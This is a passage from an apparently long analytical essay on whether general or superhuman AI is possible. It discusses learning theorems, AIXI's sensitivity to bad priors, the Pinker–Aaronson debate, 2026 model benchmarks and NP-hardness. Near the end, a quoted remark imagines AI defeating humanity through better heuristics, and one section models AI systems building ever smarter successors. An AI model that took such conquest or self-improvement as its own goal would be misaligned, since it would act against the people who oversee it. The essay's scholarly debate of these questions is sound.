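Belot also asks how often learners fail, without averaging over problems as the better-known no-free-lunch theorems do. In his simplest case, a learner succeeds on an endless sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, the learner's guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so a finite string of opening digits is enough to reconstruct any sequence it learns. You could list all the finite strings, but by Cantor's diagonal argument you could not list all the endless sequences, so the learner succeeds on a vanishingly small part of them.

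Belot also considers an easier standard, on which the learner may keep making mistakes as long as their share of all its guesses falls to zero. He compares the learner's successes with its failures using a game in which two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits of any length. The second player wins if the learner fails on the resulting sequence. She can always win by adding, on each turn, at least as many digits as the sequence already has, each the opposite of what the learner would guess. After each of her turns, at least half of the learner's guesses have been wrong, so the share of mistakes never falls to zero.

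When both the learner and the sequences are computable, the learner has as many successes as failures, in the sense that each can be put in an infinite list. Belot shows that failures are still far more common by the game's standard, once it is adapted to computable sequences. Every learner also has what he calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess and succeeds only where the original learner fails.

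These results are stronger than Wolpert's in one respect, because they don't depend on treating all problems as equally likely. But they apply to people too, so we can't infer from them whether a machine could outperform us on the sequences we care about.

### Powerful predictors have to be complex

No program can learn every computable sequence, but one might still learn all those with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits. Legg proved that a predictor can do this only if its own complexity is at least about n. For example, a 500-bit predictor cannot learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. It gets every digit wrong in the sequence that does the opposite of its guesses, and that sequence needs only a few bits more than the predictor itself, so its complexity is well under 1,000 bits.

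A predictor of about the necessary size does exist. For n = 1,000, it works like this:

1. It contains one number, h, which is how many programs of up to 1,000 bits go on printing digits forever. Writing h down takes about 1,000 bits.
2. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough digits.
3. It then picks the first program whose output matches the data, and guesses that program's next digit.

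Once the data are long enough to tell the h sequences apart, the predictor makes no more mistakes. However, no general method can find h. Legg also proved that for large enough n, a given set of consistent axioms can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits. His argument is like Chaitin's, and Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

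Legg's theorem is probably the best mathematical support for Pinker's doubt about a "wonder algorithm". If the phrase means a short, elegant program that can learn any computable pattern up to a high level of complexity, the theorem rules it out, even with unlimited time and data. It does not rule out long programs, such as a trained neural network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, which takes up 1.6 trillion bits. The code that trains such a network can be short, because most of the network's complexity comes from the training data.

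A short program can also learn many sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repeating blocks will eventually predict any sequence that repeats a block of a million random bits, even though the shortest description of that sequence takes about a million bits. Legg's theorem only rules out a short program that learns every sequence of that complexity.

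### Whether nature plays the adversary

The sequences that defeat a predictor are built by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. An obvious reply to Putnam is that natural processes don't work this way. Legg proved a result that supports this reply, using a simple predictor. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next digit using the first one that matches the data. It eventually learns every sequence for which some program generates the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. A process that defeated it would have to exceed that limit again and again. For the 300th digit, the limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps.

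So if nature has to produce its patterns in a reasonable time, a single short program can eventually learn all of them. Belot cites a similar, older theorem, which Blum and Blum summarized this way: the learnable sequences are essentially those that a program can compute rapidly.

But Legg's predictor is too slow to use. After only 100 digits, it may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. Any predictor fast enough to be useful can be defeated by a sequence that is almost as fast to compute, because each digit is just the opposite of the predictor's guess. Legg points out that his complexity theorem therefore still holds when you take computing time into account. Nature could generate sequences that defeat any practical predictor, so the reply to Putnam has to be that it usually doesn't. The success of science is good evidence for this, though it doesn't prove that practical predictors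 can learn every important pattern.

The reply is weakest when other agents are involved. A trader who has a copy of a rival's program can run it and bet against its next move, and a general might do the same with an enemy's planning software. But the opponent needs both the program and enough computing power to run it in time to carry out Putnam's construction exactly. People facing a much faster machine would have neither unless they used machines of their own.

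Agents that predict each other also cause trouble for AIXI. AIXI is not computable, and it considers only environments that a program can compute or at least approximate from below. If two AIXIs met, each would be part of the other's environment. That environment might not be among the ones they consider, in which case their usual guarantees would not apply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory of universal agents to agents that are part of the world they predict and learn alongside others. This is closer to the situation of a real machine, which shares its world with people and other machines. But the theory starts from AIXI, which has a problem even when no other agent is around.

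### How a bad reference machine can ruin AIXI

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on Solomonoff's method. If a new machine can run the old machine's programs after reading a 500-bit translator, switching to the new machine raises the bound on wrong guesses by at most 500. Solomonoff saw the choice of machine as an opportunity, since a researcher can build in existing knowledge by giving useful concepts short codes.

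Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. Its actions affect what it sees, so a bad prior can keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the prior. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any policy that a program can follow, however foolish, such as always pressing the left button.
2. Give a weight of 1/2 to a "hell" environment. It behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but after the first departure it pays nothing, forever.
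3. Give the ordinary mixture itself a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.
4. While the agent obeys, hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can favor one over the other. The probability of hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%.
5. Disobeying therefore offers at most a 1% chance of the maximum reward, which is worth less than 0.01. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from obeying, it will obey.

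A person who never leaves the village because they believe leaving is fatal is in much the same position. Leike and Hutter apply the result to an agent that earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI also gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The threat works only on an agent that looks ahead, so AIXI predicts well if it maximizes only the next reward.

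Another example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that counts only the rewards from its first m steps. Every program for the reference machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, and all the scrambles are equally likely. Every action then leads to the same expected reward, so any behavior counts as optimal.

Some of these machines are more contrived than others. For the indifference prior, the translator from the bad machine to the ordinary one takes m bits, so an agent with a lifetime of a million steps needs a million-bit translator, which is clearly unnatural. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, it takes only 7 bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the foolish policy, but many foolish policies are short. Requiring short translators would therefore not exclude every dogmatic machine, and it only moves the problem to the choice of the machine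 you are translating from. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller had earlier tried to define a natural universal machine, but failed because the probabilities he was looking for don't exist.

Scores on the Legg–Hutter measure also depend on the choice of machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when you calculate the measure with another. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score almost the maximum, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter also show that, for every policy, no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because you can always invent an environment that rewards the first policy's choices and punishes all others. Hutter had proved this for AIXI, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the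 choice of machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action. So making the agent computable doesn't solve the problem.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance over time approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But an agent can meet that standard even if it falls into a trap, as long as it then behaves perfectly inside it. BayesExp also has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

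*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise accepts that a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging on the best actions, and mentions Thompson sampling as a helpful form of exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior above, it would need about a hundred picks on average before it chose a hypothesis other than hell. If it then pressed the right button, it would either keep receiving rewards and know that the threat was false, or, if the threat was real, never receive a reward again.

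## Whether intelligence can be general without being universal

No program can learn every pattern that a computer could generate, and probably no person can either. People still learn chemistry, Portuguese and plumbing, so a learner can be good at a wide range of things without being universal. Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is confused even in this weaker sense. He called it "meaningless" in his exchange with Aaronson, and his argument doesn't rely on any theorem.

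### Pinker's argument from goals and environments

The reasoning that leads to his "better and better gadgets" goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Using information means carrying out computations that reflect the laws of the world, such as logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.
2. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal. A clever way to win a basketball game is a stupid way to lose one on purpose.
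3. It also depends on the environment. A strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.
4. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so they have to come from outside the system.
5. No physical system knows all the laws of its world in advance, down to the last flap of a butterfly's wing.
6. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

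The first five steps are plausible, but the sixth doesn't follow from them. Steps 2 and 3 are about strategies, and one player can have many strategies. A coach who knows how to win a game can use the same knowledge to lose it on purpose. A machine that takes the goal and the rules as part of its input might use a single mechanism to find good strategies for a great many combinations of the two. Step 5 rules out a machine that knows every rule beforehand, but it doesn't rule out one that can read the rules it is given.

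Pinker also doubts that anybody would want such a machine. He asks who cares whether the best driver would make a good babysitter. In the dialogue with Walker, Deutsch answered that fifty years ago, washing machines had custom circuits that could do nothing else. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that programming one cost less than designing a new circuit. Pinker replied that you couldn't run a modern video game on that chip, and Deutsch agreed that some hardware will always be specialized.

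Deutsch's better argument for breadth is that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. Someone in 1900 who wondered how to generate unlimited electricity would not have thought of uranium, and a machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. This argument applies more to research than to driving. Pinker accepted that such a machine might need unrestricted knowledge, but saw no reason why it would also need unrestricted goals.

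Pinker faces a further difficulty because he defends the general factor of intelligence, or g, in people. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and g is the statistical factor behind this pattern. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson passed on the writer Sarah Constantin's question of why g couldn't extend well beyond the human maximum. Pinker compared g to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that programs of the 1970s could already recall strings of digits far better than any human, but that this ability didn't help cure cancer.

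He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognize, though no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and cold breath. Aaronson replied that if we could recognize a superintelligence, the concept is coherent, and the remaining question is whether one could physically exist. As an example, he suggested a mind that is to the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was to an average person. Aaronson sees no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget constrained it, and it didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory.

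Aaronson then imagined a 19th-century skeptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing hard calculations, and asks what could be gained by bundling such different abilities. The skeptic would have been right to warn designers that each ability would be hard to build, but wrong to call the device incoherent. The example only partly supports Aaronson. A phone does all these things only because people wrote a separate program for each, so it shows that one machine can hold many skills but not that one method can acquire them.

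### The argument from trade-offs

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly thinks you can't optimize every dimension of a mind at once, just as you can't with anything else people make or nature produces. A mind that does everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs but excellent at none. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

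The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument the same year, in an essay he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks the reader to imagine an organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says such an organism can be defined but couldn't exist. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence, because adapting a brain or a network to one task makes it worse at others. He calls this a "No Free Lunch principle", but he deliberately doesn't base it on the No Free Lunch theorems, whose assumptions he thinks are too limited.

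One of Hoel's readers objected that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever trade-offs exist. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a system that is already as good as its resources allow. Below that limit, a system can improve at one thing without getting worse at another, and humans may be far below it. The reader compared Hoel's argument to saying that no machine can be superhumanly fast because nothing can travel faster than light.

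A toy model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a system that devotes b units of computing power to a task succeeds at it with probability

1 − 2⁻ᵇ

With ten units, a specialist that spends them all on one task succeeds at it 99.9% of the time and fails at everything else. A generalist that spends one unit on each of the ten tasks succeeds half the time. So with the same number of units, the specialist does better at its own task, as Kelly and Hoel say. But a generalist with 100 units can spend ten on each task and match all ten specialists. A specialist with 100 units would still be better at its one task, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

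The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* makes this argument without the formula. No program can do arithmetic more accurately than 100% of the time, so extra resources eventually stop improving a specialized program, and a general one can catch up. A commenter added that some of the specialized program's advantage comes from stored results, such as a chess program's table of good openings. A general program that knew the rules could build the same table and then play as well.

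The model leaves out the effect of one task on another. Learning two tasks together can help when they have something in common, as physics and engineering do, and can hurt when they compete for the same part of a network. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the network, so an analogy with tardigrades can't settle it. Hoel had expected that AI systems would need to switch between separate modules to do very well at multiple tasks, but he has since conceded that individual systems do so without switching. He now expects AI as general as a human in his lifetime, though he still thinks a true superintelligence is impossible.

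### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term means human-level intelligence, and that humans are highly specialized but can't see that they are. As an example, he said people "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

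Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in what it is learning. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747, even if Magnus Carlsen doesn't play chess perfectly.

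LeCun gave a fuller answer in a paper with three co-authors, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). LeCun and his co-authors deny that they are confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

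The sliver is certainly tiny. A rule that turns 50 yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer can give either answer for each of the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of facts, which is more than a thousand trillion. Specifying an arbitrary rule takes one bit per combination, so a brain or computer with a trillion bits of memory can represent almost none of these rules. But nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. The count shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already accepted, but it has little bearing on whether they can learn a wide range of useful things.

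Hassabis also claimed too much, because Putnam showed that no computable learner can learn every computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. Deutsch's argument from universal computation doesn't overcome this limit, because being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to learn it. Kelly adds that all computers are equivalent only if you ignore time, and that in practice speed can be a matter of life or death.

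Much of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. In the sense used here, it doesn't require being the best at every task. Carlsen loses to computers at chess, but that doesn't mean people can do only a few things.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject seven definitions of AGI, each as inconsistent, unachievable or impossible to test. They recommend aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They don't define "useful", and they leave open which design would work, though they favor systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan.

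This goal is more demanding than most of the definitions they reject. A system that met it and then learned the tasks would greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, or could go on to do so. Bostrom would call it a superintelligence. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. The goal and the slogan are compatible if one learner can become either specialist but not both at once. This is a mild restriction for software, because you can copy the learner and train one copy for each job.

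### One mind or many

Aaronson avoids having to define intelligence by starting from a mind that existed, Einstein's. If thinking is a kind of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and run it a thousand times faster. Given only the physics known in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity less than four days later, since Einstein took ten years to get from one to the other. After one year it would have had a thousand years to think. Nobody could carry this out, but Aaronson argues that it breaks no law of logic or physics.

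Pinker pointed out Einstein's own weak spots and objected that a sped-up Bertrand Russell would take only nanoseconds to recommend, as the real one did, that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to a world government. That is a fair warning about trusting fast geniuses, but it doesn't restore the argument from goals and environments, because Einstein was a specialist by Pinker's standards and his fast copy would still transform physics. Aaronson also adds thousands of fast copies each of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, all talking to one another. Together they would cover far more than any one of them could.

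A crowd of simulated scientists might not be one intelligence. Bostrom's definition leaves out the scientific community for this reason, because it isn't an intellect. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* proposes collecting all our specialized algorithms into one big one, which raises the same question. The combined algorithm would need a way to choose among its specialists, and choosing takes knowledge too. Suppose each specialist is right 95% of the time in its own subject and useless outside it. If the chooser picks the right specialist 90% of the time, the whole system is right only about 86% of the time. It does worse on problems that span several subjects, such as designing a drug trial, where the chemistry affects the statistics.

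Some AI models already work partly this way, by sending each piece of input to whichever part of the network suits it. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign that specialization works better even inside a system that looks general, but it could equally be a sign that a general system can contain specialists. Human minds may be similar. Kelly borrows the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's idea that each of us is a society of minds, with separate processes for deduction, emotion, spatial reasoning and memory. If a person made up of such parts still counts as one intelligence, a machine should too. Whether a system counts as one intelligence probably depends on how well its parts share information and whether they work toward the same ends.

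Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) gives a reason to expect many agents instead of one. Arguing against central planning, Hayek said that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows about a particular machine, customer or half-empty ship, and that much of it changes before anyone could report it to a planner. Prices let people coordinate without gathering this knowledge in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

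A machine could read far more reports than a planning office, but it would still need someone to write them, and people often can't put what they know into words or have reasons not to. So Hayek's argument counts against a single mind that runs everything from the center, but not against a very capable mind that buys tin at the market price like everybody else. The argument also doesn't require the agents to be different from each other. A company could put a copy of one model in every factory and ship, and each copy would learn local facts that the others lacked. The copies would form a society in Hayek's sense, but unlike the people he had in mind, they could have the same skills and perhaps the same goals.

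Many proposals for advanced AI do resemble societies. Kelly expects people to combine various kinds of artificial thinking into complex societies of mind that will exceed us in many dimensions, though he thinks no single one will do everything better than we do. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to build the strongest specialists for fields such as medicine and then design the coordination between them. Cost also favors dividing the work, because routine tasks don't need the most capable model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a new Meta model that does repetitive work while a bigger model plans. The Meta model costs $0.10 per million input tokens (short units of text), one eightieth of the price of Anthropic's top model.

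### How broad current models are

If the trade-off argument applied strictly to today's systems, a model that got much better at mathematics should get worse at something else. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good test. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the model as the likely beginning of AGI. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is far short of universal intelligence.

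The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The computer-use figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from The Next Web (2026), which also relied on OpenAI's results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
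| Science workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary software) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Every score rose, but the puzzle score depends heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. Even the lower figure is eight times the score of Astra's predecessor. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. These puzzles come closest to testing general intelligence as defined here, because players have to work out the rules themselves.

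So at the current level, improvement in one field doesn't have to come at the expense of others. But a specialist might still do better with the same resources, and companies act as if that were true. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it also offered a version set up for lawyers, which scored higher on legal work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Google has a separate model for robots, which sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In 2022 Pinker pointed out that nobody used GPT-3 to write legal briefs except to show how well it could fake one. That observation is out of date, but the lawyers' version suggests he was right that tailoring a system to its task helps.

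No model is best at everything. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on its broad index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra leads in scientific research tasks, building 3D scenes and planning for robots, but trails Fable in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

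TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a hard programming test, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 89.3% on a later version of OSWorld. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it at automating work, by 53.9% to 51.4%. The models' ranking therefore depends on which tasks you count and how you weight them, much as Pinker would expect. This matters less than he suggests, because the leading models are all strong on most of the same tests.

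Their weaknesses are easier to see in tests of reliability. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that also tracks made-up answers, is scored from −100 to +100. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the best score in mid-November was 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. Such errors are a serious weakness for an accountant who needs every figure to be right, even though the system can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

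High scores across many tests show that one system can do many kinds of work that people once expected to need separate programs. The scores are weaker evidence about work nobody has turned into a test. A benchmark needs tasks with a clear start, a clear end and a way to mark the answer, and running a school or settling a strike has none of these. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to have the most impact and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. A model could do well in all 11 of their fields and poorly in the ones they left out, and readers couldn't tell this from the results.

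## Hard problems and the physical limits of computing

A system can have a correct method for solving a problem and still run out of time on a larger version. Suppose you are planning a project with n yes-or-no decisions and a long list of conditions, each of the form "either A goes ahead, or B doesn't, or C does". Finding a set of decisions that meets every condition is a problem called 3-SAT. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, so each extra decision doubles the work. If your computer can handle 60 decisions in a day, one a thousand times faster can handle only about 70, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the problem took n² steps instead, the faster computer could handle about 32 times as many decisions.

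3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Most computer scientists believe no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

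### From hard problems to a ceiling on intelligence

Critics have used such results against ambitious forecasts about AI for decades. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes a prediction by the computer scientist Michael Rabin that they would limit AI, since many reasoning tasks involve logical deduction. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, who rejects the argument, set it out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* roughly as follows:

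1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger versions brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.
5. So even the most capable AI will change little.

The technology writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI systems that design better AI systems. One of his readers modeled a designer with an intelligence of 1 that can build a mind with an intelligence of 2. The new mind does twice as much work as its designer in the same time. If the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, the new mind can build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself. The gains shrink with each generation, and the sequence 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and so on levels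 off at 4.

This model has no runaway growth, but it still ends with a machine four times as intelligent as the people who started the process. It is unclear what "four times" means here. The model also holds computing resources fixed, and Gwern objects that a capable AI could get more.

### Searching for the right theory

Pinker gave a shorter version of the argument in his answer to Aaronson. He said the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would be "a rounding error" in the time it took to find a correct one. His arithmetic holds for blind search. If you write theories as strings of bits and try them in order of length, a thousandfold speedup lets you reach theories about ten bits longer in the same time, little more than one typed character.

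Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because his simulated Einstein already has the real one's shortcuts. The real Einstein found general relativity in ten years, so he can't have been searching blindly, and the speedup applies to those ten years. Aaronson didn't imagine a machine with better shortcuts than Einstein's because he didn't want to assume anything that might turn out to be impossible.

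This answers Pinker for any discovery within Einstein's reach. It is less clear what Einstein would have done with the rest of his thousand years. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on the exchange, imagined speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms. Davis expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers, and he doubted that anyone could say how much more a fast Einstein would have found after general relativity. One reason for this doubt is that the time needed for each new discovery might grow exponentially. If it doubled each time, a thousand times as much thinking would bring only about ten more discoveries. But ten more discoveries on the scale of general relativity would transform physics. Aaronson accepted that the extra centuries might yield little, though he considered that a radical position rather than a reasonable default.

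### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the usual belief is right, every method for solving 3-SAT is slow on some inputs, but it may be fast on the inputs that people have in practice. Gwern cites a planning program that handled a problem with 1.46 million yes-or-no variables and 141.5 million conditions, far beyond the 60 or 70 variables that are feasible by brute force. Other programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Go, generalized to boards of any size, is also hard in the worst case, yet machines play the game better than any human.

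*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-hard to decide whether any settings of a neural network with only three units would classify every training example correctly. But engineers have trained networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, because their methods don't have to work on every possible data set or fit every example perfectly.

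The same distinction undermines a more ambitious claim. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-level cognition is computationally intractable, so that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The proof concerns a machine that learns human behavior from examples. The paper argues that such a machine could also tell whether some small program fits a set of data perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, a problem known to be intractable.

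Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this step. The data in the intractable problem can come from almost any source, but human behavior is one source with a lot of structure, and a machine might learn from it even if it fails on others. He points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behavior intractable to learn, not that it is easy.

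The reply based on typical cases removes most of the support for the argument's first step. It fails when somebody has deliberately made the problem hard, as with a well-designed cipher. In the extreme case, if the sender combines a message with a secret random key of the same length and never reuses the key, no amount of intelligence or computing power can recover the message from the coded text alone.

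The theory of hard problems also relies on unproved conjectures, and an important one may be false. The exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, holds that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published what it says is a refutation by one of its internal models. The new method would still not be quick in the sense defined above, so it wouldn't settle whether NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the accompanying Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound that would still refute the hypothesis.

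Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic states in its paper that the result implies nothing about solving such problems in practice. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine OpenAI's proof with a third specialist. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere call the two results "candidate refutations", which seems the right description until specialists have checked them.

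### Approximation, speed and small advantages

An agent can often accept an answer that is close to the best. Gwern gives the example of a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference a delivery company would hardly notice. This reply is strong wherever a nearly optimal answer is still useful, as in logistics, engineering and most business decisions. It doesn't help with passwords or mathematical proofs, where an almost correct answer may be worthless. For some NP-hard problems, even a good approximation is NP-hard to find.

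He also argues that statements about growth leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same exponential growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster because it has better code or special chips. By itself, this is the weakest of his replies, because a millionfold speedup adds only 20 decisions to the planning problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a brute-force search can handle about three more decisions each year. Constant factors matter much more for the many tasks whose difficulty grows slowly, such as reading documents or testing software.

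Changing the problem may work better than solving it. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern compares this with how the US National Security Agency gets around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs, often without needing to break the cipher. This reply is strong when an agent can alter its surroundings or choose its target, but it doesn't help an agent that can only answer the question it is given.

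Gwern's remaining reply is that a small advantage can be worth a lot when it is repeated. At his peak, Magnus Carlsen had a chess rating of 2882, while a leading program of 2016 had 3358. The standard rating formula gives the program about 94% of the points in a single game. If there were no draws, it would win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. Companies and armies also compete over many decisions, so the reply is strong for any contest in which the winner takes most of the reward. It is weaker for scientific problems such as drug discovery, where a slightly better search may find only a slightly better drug.

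Gwern quotes Aaronson, who wrote that to defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Since people face the same hard problems, the limit doesn't protect them from a rival that handles those problems better.

### Energy, speed and memory

Physics limits every computer, including the brain. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

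kT ln 2

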